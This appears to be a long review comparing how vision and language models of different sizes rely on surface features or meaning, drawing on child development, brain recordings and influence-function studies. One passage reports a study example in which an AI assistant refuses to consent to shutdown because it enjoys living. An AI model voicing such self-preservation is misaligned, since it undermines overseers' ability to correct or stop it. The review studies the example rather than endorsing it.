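The third experiment used 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes and 16 textures, and was the closest to the test for children. The preference for shape was weaker here, and some networks preferred texture when the shapes were large. When the shapes appeared in random positions, an untrained ResNet-50 was close to chance. The version trained on labelled images chose shape more often, and two trained vision transformers also chose it more often than their untrained counterparts. Training therefore made the networks more sensitive to shape, even when the shapes were new to them.

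One of the networks was trained, without labels or language, on video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It still chose by shape in 70% to 80% of trials on a white background. This is surprising if children's shape bias depends on learning words, as many accounts hold. But an untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape in the first experiment, where matching shapes were in exactly the same place. Overlapping pixels may explain that result and perhaps part of the trained networks' scores.

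The two studies conflict less than they seem to. People go by shape even when texture covers the whole picture, whereas many networks do so only when the background is clean. Part of the difference may be that networks have trouble separating an object from its background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) likewise found that removing the background texture raised shape-bias scores, even though the shapes stayed the same. Tartaglini and colleagues also suggest that having people answer by pointing to outline icons may encourage them to go by shape. Huber and colleagues used similar icons, so their figures for children may be somewhat high.

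### How far newer models have closed the gap

Progress is hard to judge from the shape bias score because it can rise just because a model has become worse at recognising texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model naming the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one naming the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

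Limiting the possible answers also has a large effect. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks, an older type of image model that includes ResNet-50, on the cue-conflict pictures. When the networks could use all of their labels, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, a shape bias of 16%. When they could use only the test's own categories, they named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%, a shape bias of 40%.

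Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate pictures for shape and texture. For each picture, they find where the correct label comes in the model's ranking of all its labels, then average over N pictures:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rank

A correct label in first place scores 1, and one in second place scores 1/2. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. On this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original test, so it no longer seemed to favour texture. But the new pictures don't put shape and texture in conflict, so they show how well a model can use each cue by itself, not which one it relies on when the two conflict. The shape pictures also show different categories (such as clocks) from the texture pictures (such as strawberries), so the preference may partly reflect which categories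 are easier.

The researchers then tested three versions each of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of vision models trained on very large collections of images. All six had a statistically significant shape preference on the new test. On the original test, all three DINOv2 versions did, but only one OpenCLIP version did, and it was not the largest. These results show that a preference exists but not how strong it is, so they cannot be compared directly with the 97% for adults.

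Training method also matters. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that traditional convolutional networks favour texture, while generative models, which learn to produce images, lean much more towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding guidance from language during training moved image models from texture towards shape. The old gap has narrowed for some kinds of model, but these studies do not show that it has closed or that model size narrows it.

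### Written words and pictured objects

Models that take both images and text offer a cleaner comparison of sizes. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested seven conflicts between cues, though not shape against texture. In one, a picture of one object had the name of another written across it. The models chose which of 16 options best described the image, and people answered the same questions.

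| Model or group | Answers that named the pictured object (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 96.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 1B | 39.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 95.2 |
| People | 67.5 |

This is the only consistent change with size that Gavrikov and colleagues found, and it is large. Both answers involve meaning, because a model has to read the written word and connect it to a category before it can choose it, so the change only resembles a shift from surface to meaning. The largest models also went well past people instead of becoming more like them.

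The larger models could still use the text. Qwen3.5-9B chose the written word 12% of the time when the question was neutral and 98.5% of the time when the prompt directed it to the text. In the spelling probes, too, larger models kept surface information and made it available when a task required it.

The test closest to a shape-versus-texture conflict combined the blurred, large-scale pattern of one picture with the fine detail of another. People went by the large-scale pattern 79.5% of the time, while no model did so more than 61%. The models' preference stayed fairly stable as they grew. The test is only a rough substitute for a test of shape, because fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture.

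### Choosing the odd one out

Naming tests cover only a few categories. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) instead used a large collection of human judgements about which of three pictured objects is the odd one out, covering 1,854 kinds of object. Chance is 33%, as in Xu and colleagues' odd-one-out test, and the best possible score here is about 67%. For each network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as its answer.

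Agreement was unrelated to parameter count and hardly related to image classification accuracy (a correlation of 0.10). It differed substantially between networks with the same design but different training objectives, and was about the same for networks with different designs but the same objective.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the networks had the relevant information but gave it the wrong weight. They learned a table of weights, W, from some of the human choices and applied it to the activations x of objects held back from training:

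S_ab = (W x_a) · (W x_b)

P(a and b are the closest pair) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the corresponding pairs have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Reweighting raised agreement substantially. The best networks, which had learned from captioned images or from a very large labelled collection, reached 60% to 61.5%. Much of the information people use could therefore be read from the activations, although it did not dominate them.

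These networks agreed with people more than those trained on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million labelled photographs. But among the networks trained with captions, agreement differed little even though the number of training images ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion. The variety of the data and the form of supervision seem to matter more than the amount of data. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more images alone would close the remaining gap.

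### What people and networks base their choices on

An agreement score does not show which properties the choices depend on. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, looked for these properties in 4.7 million human choices and 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, a network similar to VGG-19. They reduced each set to dimensions that predicted the choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. Each object had a score of zero or more on every dimension, and most scores were close to zero.

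Two experts judged whether each dimension was semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "green"), a mixture or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people. Visual and mixed dimensions played a much larger role in VGG-16 and in four other networks the experts rated. An automatic check based on a text model gave a similar result. A network can therefore make many of the same choices as people for different reasons, for example by grouping a lettuce with a cabbage because both are green.

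VGG-16 dates from 2014, and Mahner and colleagues did not compare networks of different sizes, so larger networks may rely more on semantic dimensions. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) compare models of different sizes at several levels of abstraction in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. As Marks and Tegmark did for truth, they computed a difference in mean activations, in this case between images with and without a concept. They then added this difference to the model's activations while it answered a question about another image. The table shows how often the model then mentioned the concept, at the layer where this worked best.

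| Concept | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, such as a cat | 60% | 64% | 61% | 65% |
| Visual style, such as cartoon | 15% | 20% | 29% | 56% |
| Emotion, such as happiness | 90% | 87% | 56% | 67% |
| Abstract concept, such as justice | 30% | 36% | 17% | 16% |

In the larger models, the effect for abstract concepts was spread more evenly over the layers. Deng and colleagues think the extra depth helps models build complex meanings. But the success rate for abstract concepts rose in only one of the two families, while the rate for visual style, a surface feature, rose in both. One would expect the opposite if larger models relied less on surface features and more on meaning. Both patterns are tentative because each family had only two sizes.

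### From shape to kind

Shape is itself a surface feature. *Are Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Initially Attuned to Object Function* notes that an orange and a basketball are different kinds of thing even though both are round, and that a beanbag chair and an armchair are both chairs despite their different shapes. Shape is usually a better guide than texture to what something is, so a model that shifts from texture to shape can become more accurate without its representations becoming any more meaning-based.

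Tartaglini and colleagues counted two pictures as having the same shape only if they came from the same source image, so two different cats did not match. A network can therefore score 100% without representing what cats have in common.

Children also develop beyond a preference for shape. *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that infants begin by naming objects by shape, whereas adults use both shape and function and give priority to function. People can see an object's shape at a glance, but they have to handle it or watch it being used to learn what it is for. Function also involves relations, such as those between a spoon, the person holding it and the food, so the move from shape to function resembles Gentner's relational shift.

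When an experimenter names a new object and demonstrates what it does, typically developing young children extend the name to an object with a different shape but the same function. Infants can learn to do this too. The change is therefore partly in what children notice without help. Researchers disagree about how much concepts contribute even to the early shape bias. According to *How children generalize novel nouns*, some regard the bias as a bottom-up response to what children see, and others think early concepts influence it. On the second view, children choose by shape because they take it as a sign of what kind of thing an object is.

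Shape bias and reliance on kind are separate, as the ages in these experiments show most clearly. Huber's 4- to 6-year-olds already gave shape answers 88% of the time. At the same ages, many children in Godwin and Fisher's experiments still extended a hidden property to something with the same shape and colour rather than to something of the same kind. In Asplin's study, judgements about altered animals were still changing after the age of ten. A child can therefore prefer shape to texture almost as strongly as an adult does, years before favouring kind over appearance as much as an adult does.

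Children's perception of shape also continues to develop. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, 4- and 5-year-olds looked for parts of objects in two-tone pictures. When asked to find a hat, many pointed to a hat-like outline in the wrong place, apparently because they relied on local outlines without organising the picture as a whole.

Some vision-language models have nearly the opposite problem. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect at both. The models seem to rely on knowledge of categories where people can use shape alone. A model that already uses meaning heavily may therefore score low on a shape test because it perceives form poorly.

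## Brain recordings from adults and children compared with models

Children's answers depend heavily on how an experimenter questions them, and models' answers depend on the prompt. Brain recordings partly avoid this problem because a person only has to listen to a story or look at pictures. Researchers give a model the same story or pictures and measure how well its activations predict activity in the person's brain.

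### Predicting brain activity from activations

Researchers usually compare AI models with brain recordings by using an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the AI model's activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies that compared models with brain scans, and 22 of them used this method.

For each word or picture, the researcher has an activation (a row of the table X) and the recorded brain responses (a row of the table Y). The regression finds the weights W that minimise

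‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights to keep the regression from fitting noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the weights for one electrode are 2 and −1. A word with the activation (3, 1) then has a predicted response of 5. The researcher uses the weights to predict responses to words or pictures held back from the regression. The brain score is the correlation between these predictions and the recorded responses. Brain recordings are noisy, so most scores are low. A correlation of 0.1 means the predictions account for about 1% of the variation.

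An encoding model works like a linear probe that predicts brain activity, and it has a similar weakness. A high score shows that the language model's activations contain information related to brain activity, but not which information. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) analyses one set of scans in which the position and length of each sentence gave a score of 0.149 without any language model. A surface feature that affects both the brain and the language model can therefore raise the score, just as shared meaning can.

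### Children, teenagers and adults listening to a story

In *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025) recorded from 7,427 electrodes implanted in 46 people with epilepsy, aged 2 to 46, as they listened to a French audiobook of *The Little Prince*. The researchers described each speech sound by phonetic features, such as whether it is voiced, and each word by its frequency and part of speech. They then used regression to predict these features from brain activity.

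Phonetic features were readable in all three age groups (2–5, 6–11, and 12 and over), with no significant difference between them. Word features were significantly harder to read in the youngest group than in the other two (p = 0.039 and 0.034). The youngest children had clear language responses in the superior temporal gyrus, an area on the side of the brain that processes speech, but only the older groups had detectable word-level responses in association cortex, which combines information from other areas. Phonetic signals peaked about 150 milliseconds after a sound began and soon disappeared, while word signals peaked at about 350 milliseconds and lasted up to two seconds.

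The word-level features here, such as frequency and part of speech, do not measure meaning. "Doctor" and "physician" have the same meaning but different frequencies, and part of speech is grammatical. The change with age is therefore from sounds towards words, not from form to meaning. A missing signal also does not show that a child lacks the knowledge, since two-year-olds already understand many words. The evidence is modest because the p-values are close to 0.05 and all the participants had severe epilepsy.

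Evanson and colleagues then predicted the recordings from untrained and trained versions of two models: wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recorded speech, and Llama 3.1, which learns from text. The untrained models predicted some brain activity, and training improved the predictions in every age group. For Llama, the improvement was larger at ages 6–11 (p = 0.021) and 12 and over (p = 0.041) than at ages 2–5.

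Training improved Llama's predictions for the youngest group too, so Evanson and colleagues go too far in concluding that Llama learns representations present only in older brains. Clearer recordings from older participants could also explain the age difference, because they would make any improvement in a model look larger. Phonetic features showed no significant age difference, which counts against this explanation, but a study of 46 people could have missed a moderate one.

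This experiment compares a language model at different stages of training and shows that training moves it towards the adult pattern. It does not compare models of different sizes, so it does not show whether a larger model would be closer to that pattern.

The experiment also raises doubts about how much of the match depends on meaning in context. In wav2vec 2.0, a layer 80% of the way through the model predicted brain activity better than one 10% of the way through. In Llama, the two layers predicted it equally well. Evanson and colleagues suggest that Llama's early layers already represent words. If the match depended mainly on what a word means in its sentence, one would expect the deeper layer to predict better, because the model has done more to combine words by that point.

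Brain activity that matches a model more closely is not always a sign of more advanced language, either. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children*, scanned 23 Cantonese-speaking children aged 7 to 13 while they listened to a four-minute story. Activations from Gemma 3 1B predicted the scans with an average correlation of 0.174. This average covers only the best-predicted quarter of locations in each brain region, so it is higher than a whole-brain average would be.

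In some regions, the model predicted brain activity less well in children who scored higher on literacy and word dictation for their age. If brains came to resemble language models as language skills improved, we would expect it to predict these children's brain activity better. But this comparison included only 16 children, seven of whom had a specific learning disorder, and only one size of model.

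### Larger language models and adult brains

Comparisons of model sizes have used recordings from adults. *Scale matters*, a study in *eLife*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of ten adults with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. It predicted the recordings from four families of language models, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Each doubling of model size raised prediction scores by roughly the same amount, until they levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. One 66-billion-parameter model scored lower. A reviewer thought the results looked more like a decline after 13 billion than a plateau.

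The scores also rose with model size within the GPT-Neo family, whose developers trained all the models on the same text. Each of the three larger models, with 1.3 to 20 billion parameters, did significantly better than the 125-million-parameter model at about a third of the electrodes. This comparison separates the effect of size from that of the amount of training text, although the largest model also splits text into tokens differently.

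The researchers kept only the 160 electrodes whose activity they could predict from GloVe's fixed word vectors, which may have favoured responses to individual words. The same reviewer asked whether the larger models were simply becoming more like GloVe. That can't be the whole explanation, because both the smallest and the largest GPT-Neo models predicted the recordings much better than GloVe did. However, GloVe had only 50 numbers per word, compared with 768 in the smallest GPT-Neo model.

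The layer that best matched the brain recordings came relatively earlier in larger models. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, it was about three-quarters of the way through (around layer 9 of 12). In the largest, most electrodes matched best in the first quarter (by about layer 11 of 44). The researchers suggest that larger models build the representations that match the brain in about as many layers as smaller ones, then use the remaining layers to predict the next word. Keeman's emotion probes also peaked at similar layer numbers in small and large models.

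Size may also affect the order of processing. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared brain recordings of people listening to speech with a family of language models that differ only in size. Larger models' activations predicted brain activity better, and the order of their layers more closely matched the order of the brain's responses over time.

More training text, by contrast, may soon stop improving how well models predict brain activity. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further training made the models better at predicting words but not at predicting brain activity.

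### Image models from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained their own four DINOv3 image models on the same 1.7 billion images, which allowed a cleaner comparison of sizes. They then used the models to predict brain scans of eight adults looking at photographs.

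| Parameters | Average brain score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The differences are statistically significant, but increasing model size about 50 times raised the score by only 0.011. Training had a much larger effect. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 before training and 0.09 after. Its final score was lower than that of even the smallest of the four models, although the researchers trained it for longer and did not include it in the size comparison.

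These averages include many places in the brain that the models predict poorly, and they don't show how the effect of model size varied between areas. Increasing model size improved predictions most in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. In V1 and V2, the first areas of cortex to process visual input, size made a significant difference only among the smallest models. Early visual areas respond mainly to simple patterns such as edges, so this pattern would be expected if larger models gained more in abstract information than in surface detail. But the location of a brain response is only a rough guide to its content.

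Raugel and colleagues also followed the 7-billion-parameter model through training. For each brain area, they found the half time, the point in training when the brain score reached half its final value. Half times were shorter for early visual areas than for prefrontal ones. They correlated with each area's distance from V1 (0.91) and with how much the area expands between infancy and adulthood (0.88).

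The areas that the model matched last are therefore the ones that grow most during childhood. But the brain data came only from adults, so the parallel with development is indirect. Direct evidence would require an experiment showing that, as children get older, their responses in these areas become more like those of later checkpoints.

Raugel and colleagues also compared kinds of training images. They trained three 300-million-parameter models on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope pictures of cells. The model trained on everyday photographs had the highest brain scores, even in V1. A larger model trained on unsuitable images may therefore match the brain less well than a smaller one trained on suitable images.

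### Word ratings and meaning shared between brains

A brain score combines every kind of information that helps predict a response. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) divided meaning into ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion, animacy (how alive something is) and causality. Twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on each dimension.

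The researchers then used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, to record one person telling eight stories and 22 others listening to them. They used the ratings to estimate how the speaker's brain responded to each dimension, and predicted the listeners' brain activity from those estimates. If these estimates make the predictions more accurate than the sounds alone allow, the speaker and listeners probably share some response to meaning.

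Ratings from people and from all five models predicted the listeners' brain activity about equally well. Differences appeared only in how the ten dimensions related to one another. For models ranked as larger, these relationships were more similar to those for people, both in the ratings and in the brain patterns that the ratings predicted. But the larger models' ratings of emotion and animacy were not significantly closer to people's (p = 0.083 and 0.211).

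Hong and colleagues also measured how much of the brain activity predicted by each model's ratings could be predicted from people's ratings. This overlap increased with model rank for eight dimensions, including animacy, but not for emotion or causality. Emotion had the least overlap. The researchers suggest that the meaning of emotion depends on bodily and social experience that models trained on text lack.

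The evidence about size is weak. The study ordered the models as GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models. The researchers relied on outside estimates and treat the order as a rough measure of capability. GPT-3.5 also differed from most of the others much more than they differed among themselves, so the trend may largely reflect a difference between one old model and four newer ones. In addition, the study used the models' answers rather than their activations. A model could give more human-like ratings just because it is better at using a rating scale, a skill GPT-3 may have lacked.

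### Whether abstraction explains the match

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, argue that models predict brain activity because models and brains both build abstract representations of meaning. Their main evidence involves intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of activations varies. The intrinsic dimension can be far smaller than the number of values in each activation. For example, a bead on a coiled wire has three coordinates in space, but its possible positions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 because its distance along the wire is enough to locate it.

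Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of every layer in six language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. A layer's intrinsic dimension correlated with how well the layer predicted brain activity (0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrodes). Probes for meaning also did best near the layers where intrinsic dimension peaked, while probes for surface features did not. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, intrinsic dimension and the ability to predict brain activity rose together during training.

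A high intrinsic dimension is not enough by itself to produce a high brain score. The researchers made random representations of words with dimensions as high as those in the models, but their brain scores levelled off at about 0.04. The models' best layers scored above 0.1 with lower dimensions. Accuracy at predicting the next word doesn't explain the brain scores well either, because it was highest in the last layer of every language model, while brain scores peaked 40% to 70% of the way through the layers.

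Cheng and colleagues also trained a layer of a speech model, WavLM, to predict brain scans better. Its intrinsic dimension increased, and probes could read more information about meaning from it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiment improved brain prediction and then measured meaning. A more direct test of their claim would increase a model's information about meaning and check whether it then predicts brain scans better.

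Before this training, WavLM was also the exception to the general pattern. Its brain scores came largely from low-level similarity to auditory cortex and were unrelated to intrinsic dimension. A model can therefore predict brain activity fairly well without much abstraction.

Abstract information may also be about grammar rather than meaning. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found in *From Language to Cognition* that models' match with the brain's language areas developed more closely with their knowledge of linguistic rules than with their ability to use language for tasks such as reasoning. A model that learns to track subjects and verbs depends less on particular words, but it may not represent what a sentence means.

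Natural stories make these possibilities hard to separate, because wording, grammar and meaning all change together from one sentence to the next. Scans of people hearing "The lawyer saved the author", "The author was saved by the lawyer" and "The author saved the lawyer" would be more informative. If larger models predict brain responses better because they capture meaning better, they should also be better at predicting similar responses to the first two sentences and a different response to the third.

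### The effect of wider activations

The main objection to comparing models of different sizes is that larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which give the regression more numbers to work with. Width also raises some similarity scores by chance, as Gröger and colleagues showed for CKA. Testing on held-out data keeps a regression from benefiting by fitting noise, but it does not remove the advantage of width. An untrained network mixes the current word with earlier ones in random ways, and a wider network produces more of these mixtures. This makes it more likely that some will track things that affect the brain, such as how far a sentence has progressed, and these relationships also hold for new sentences.

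Lin and colleagues tested 25 trained models on two sets of brain scans and three sets of reading times. Larger models made significantly better predictions on three of the five sets. They then compared trained and untrained versions of the Pythia models. The untrained versions, which had learned nothing about language, also improved with size on four of the five sets at every depth tested.

To measure what training added, Lin and colleagues subtracted each untrained model's score from the trained model's score. The difference shrank significantly with size in 14 of 20 comparisons (five datasets at four depths each). On three datasets, including both sets of brain scans, it fell to about zero in models with a few billion parameters. They conclude that width explains most of the apparent benefit of size, and that larger models may even be worse guides to how people process sentences.

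The second conclusion goes further than the subtraction allows. The following made-up scores show why.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Added by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The large trained model predicts the brain better than the small one, even though training added less to its score. Its score of 0.18 might come mostly from the same random mixtures that gave the untrained network 0.14. But training changes the whole network, so the score might also come mostly from meaning that the untrained network did not represent. Subtracting one score from the other cannot distinguish these cases. The results do show that a larger model's higher score is poor evidence of better representations unless researchers also test an untrained model of the same width.

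Another control, used by the *eLife* researchers, gives every model the same number of values by reducing its activations to the 50 directions in which they vary most. Scores were lower overall but still rose with size, although a reviewer noted that the largest models seemed to lose the most. This method may discard information about meaning, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the directions with the most variation can reflect properties that are merely easy to learn.

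AlKhamissi and colleagues compared eight model sizes and, as Lin and colleagues explain, selected the same number of units from each whole network. With this control, size did not reliably predict the match with the brain. The benefit of size therefore holds with another way of equalising width but not with this one. Width could also explain the small rise in Raugel's image models, because larger vision transformers usually have wider activations.

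López-Cardona and colleagues describe a residual approach that could avoid the problem with subtraction. Researchers first predict brain activity from a baseline, then test whether a second model can predict what is left over. If the baseline were an untrained network of the same width as the trained model, the second step would measure only what the trained model adds. If that amount grew with model size, width alone could not explain the increase.

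## Tracing answers to training texts, and training on scrambled language

Brain scores, like probes and similarity scores, describe a finished model's activations. Researchers can also estimate which training texts made a particular answer more likely. If those texts mostly share the answer's wording in small models and its subject in large ones, larger models probably generalise more by meaning. Another method is to train models on English with the words in the wrong order and measure how much worse they do.

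### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure a training text's effect is to train the model again without that text and compare the answers, but this takes a full training run for every text. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from this formula:

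influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's list of parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's prediction error on the training text. The gradient ∇f lists how much the answer's log-probability would change if each parameter rose slightly. The negative gradient of L is the direction in which training on the text pushes the parameters. H is the curvature of the error over all the training texts. Where curvature is high, even a small change to a parameter makes the model worse at predicting other texts, so a single text cannot move it far. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this limit.

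Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of an answer is (2, 1). Text A pushes the parameters by (1, 3) and text B by (0, 5). Multiplying each push by the gradient, parameter by parameter, and adding the products gives 5 for both texts. Influence divides each product by that parameter's curvature before adding. If the curvatures are 1 and 10, A's influence is 2/1 + 3/10 = 2.3 and B's is 0/1 + 5/10 = 0.5.

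An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the text would raise the answer's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. In the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted for a 52-billion-parameter model, no text had an influence as high as 1 and few exceeded 0.1, so the answers evidently came from the combined effect of many texts.

For a model of that size, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. The researchers therefore treated the layers as independent, approximated each layer's curvature with much smaller tables, and left out the attention parameters and embeddings. Calculating a gradient for every training text would have taken as much computation as training the model, so they usually searched a sample of at least 10 million passages.

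The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, which does not happen in large models. In practice, the method estimates the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, so it can miss larger changes during training, such as a reorganisation of the model's representations. A shift from form to meaning could be one of those changes.

### Shared strings and shared themes

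Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one exchange, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings with the exchange but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which were used to "existing" under their own authority. Another said that a government had no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the exchange but had a related theme, the wish to go on living or operating. In the first, a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. In the second, a man dying of thirst in the desert encounters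 a snake.

The table gives other examples from the study.

| Answer | Influential text, 810 million | Influential text, 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment on parody with the phrase "a race to the bottom" | Article on designing goals for AI agents |
| Joke about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | Satire about Brexit |
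| Solution to a sum about selling clips | Legal document about clips in a lift accident | Worked example about average numbers of friends |
| Search program with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | The same search method in another programming language |
| "The Consumer Price Index", as a measure of inflation | Economics text that names the index | Economics text that names the index |

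The last row shows that the difference is not universal. For simple facts, the influential texts often contained the answer at every size.

These examples fit a shift from form to meaning well, but the evidence comes mostly from reading them. The study didn't measure how abstract a match is, and the examples it prints are not always the top-ranked ones. For the sum about clips, the researchers skipped five of the small model's texts, which repeated words such as "add". They also set aside texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, which may have hidden some matches on wording in the larger models.

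Shared strings may also rank so high in the small model because it assigned very low probabilities to the replies, which came from an assistant larger than any of the four models. A text that contains "Nickelback" can greatly raise the probability of a reply that mentions the band if the model gave the name a low probability. A larger model may already give the name a high probability based on the context, in which case texts that match only in wording would rank lower. In all seven pairs of examples with printed scores, the small model's text had the higher influence (2.57 against 0.096 for the Bieber joke). That fits this explanation, but it would also happen if the larger model's answers depended on more texts. Comparing the models on answers to which both assign about the same probability would help to separate the two explanations.

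When the researchers counted only the influence that passed through the middle third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers, the top texts tended to be those most abstractly related to the answer. Texts that ranked high for the lower or upper third shared more words with the answer.

### Translation and word order

Translation makes differences between model sizes easier to measure. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for the shutdown exchange and for the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They then translated the exchange and the sentence into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English texts influenced the translated versions. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and rose gradually with model size, which agrees with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model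 did.

However, the researchers chose the ten texts separately for each model. If the small model's texts ranked high only because they shared English words with the query, we would not expect them to influence an answer in Korean. The larger models may also have known Korean and Turkish better.

Word order had a strong effect even in large models. The researchers invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much made-up training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence dropped sharply. Deleting the rest of that sentence had almost no further effect, so almost all the remaining influence came from the name.

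The same happened with translation from English into Mandarin. Texts with the English first were influential, and putting the Mandarin first reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten, according to the study. In its printed example, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a text with only the Mandarin scored 0.020. The pattern held at different model sizes.

Both orders express the same fact, so this is sensitivity to form, and larger models showed it too. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the words it has already processed, while its upper layers represent the words it is about to predict. Training on one order would then update the wrong layers for the other. They caution that models might still learn to generalise across word orders through changes that influence functions do not capture.

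### Later studies of facts, procedures and grammar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a numerical measure instead of reading examples. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text and traced 5,415 facts. For each fact, they ranked training texts by influence and recorded the position of the highest-ranked text that stated the fact. These texts ranked higher in larger models, and they rose in the ranking as each model trained for longer.

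In a wider test, the larger models also completed more of the facts correctly, from 16% for the smallest model to 32% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which may explain part of the trend. A text that states a fact usually names both things involved, so it shares more words with the question than a text that names only one. These larger models therefore relied more on relevant texts without relying less on shared words.

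Even in the largest model, the most influential texts were often not the ones that stated the fact. One extra training step on a text that stated the fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.90 for a step on one of the ten texts with the highest estimated influence. Many of these high-influence texts seemed to teach the model which answers are common, or which nationality goes with a name.

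Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite effect of size. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers from two models trained on the same data. The correct answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, but for only 30% with the 35-billion-parameter model. However, only 16 of the 40 questions each model answered were the same for both. Each model got half of its questions wrong, and the researchers probably had to choose rarer facts to find 20 that the larger model got wrong.

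For arithmetic and algebra, the documents that most influenced each model's responses almost never contained the answers. A document that influenced the response to one problem usually influenced responses to others of the same type with different numbers, and many of the most influential documents showed how to carry out the calculation. This is good evidence that models learn procedures that aren't tied to particular wording, but it applies to both model sizes.

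*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the effects of training data change much with model size. The researchers trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text. Collections that made a 57-million-parameter model better or worse at a test generally did the same for the largest model. Only the very smallest models' results were poor predictors of the largest model's, and only on two of the six tests. For image models, the most helpful and most harmful training pictures largely overlapped across sizes. But the largest language model in this study is smaller than the smallest one in Grosse's, and two models can improve by the same amount on a test for different reasons.

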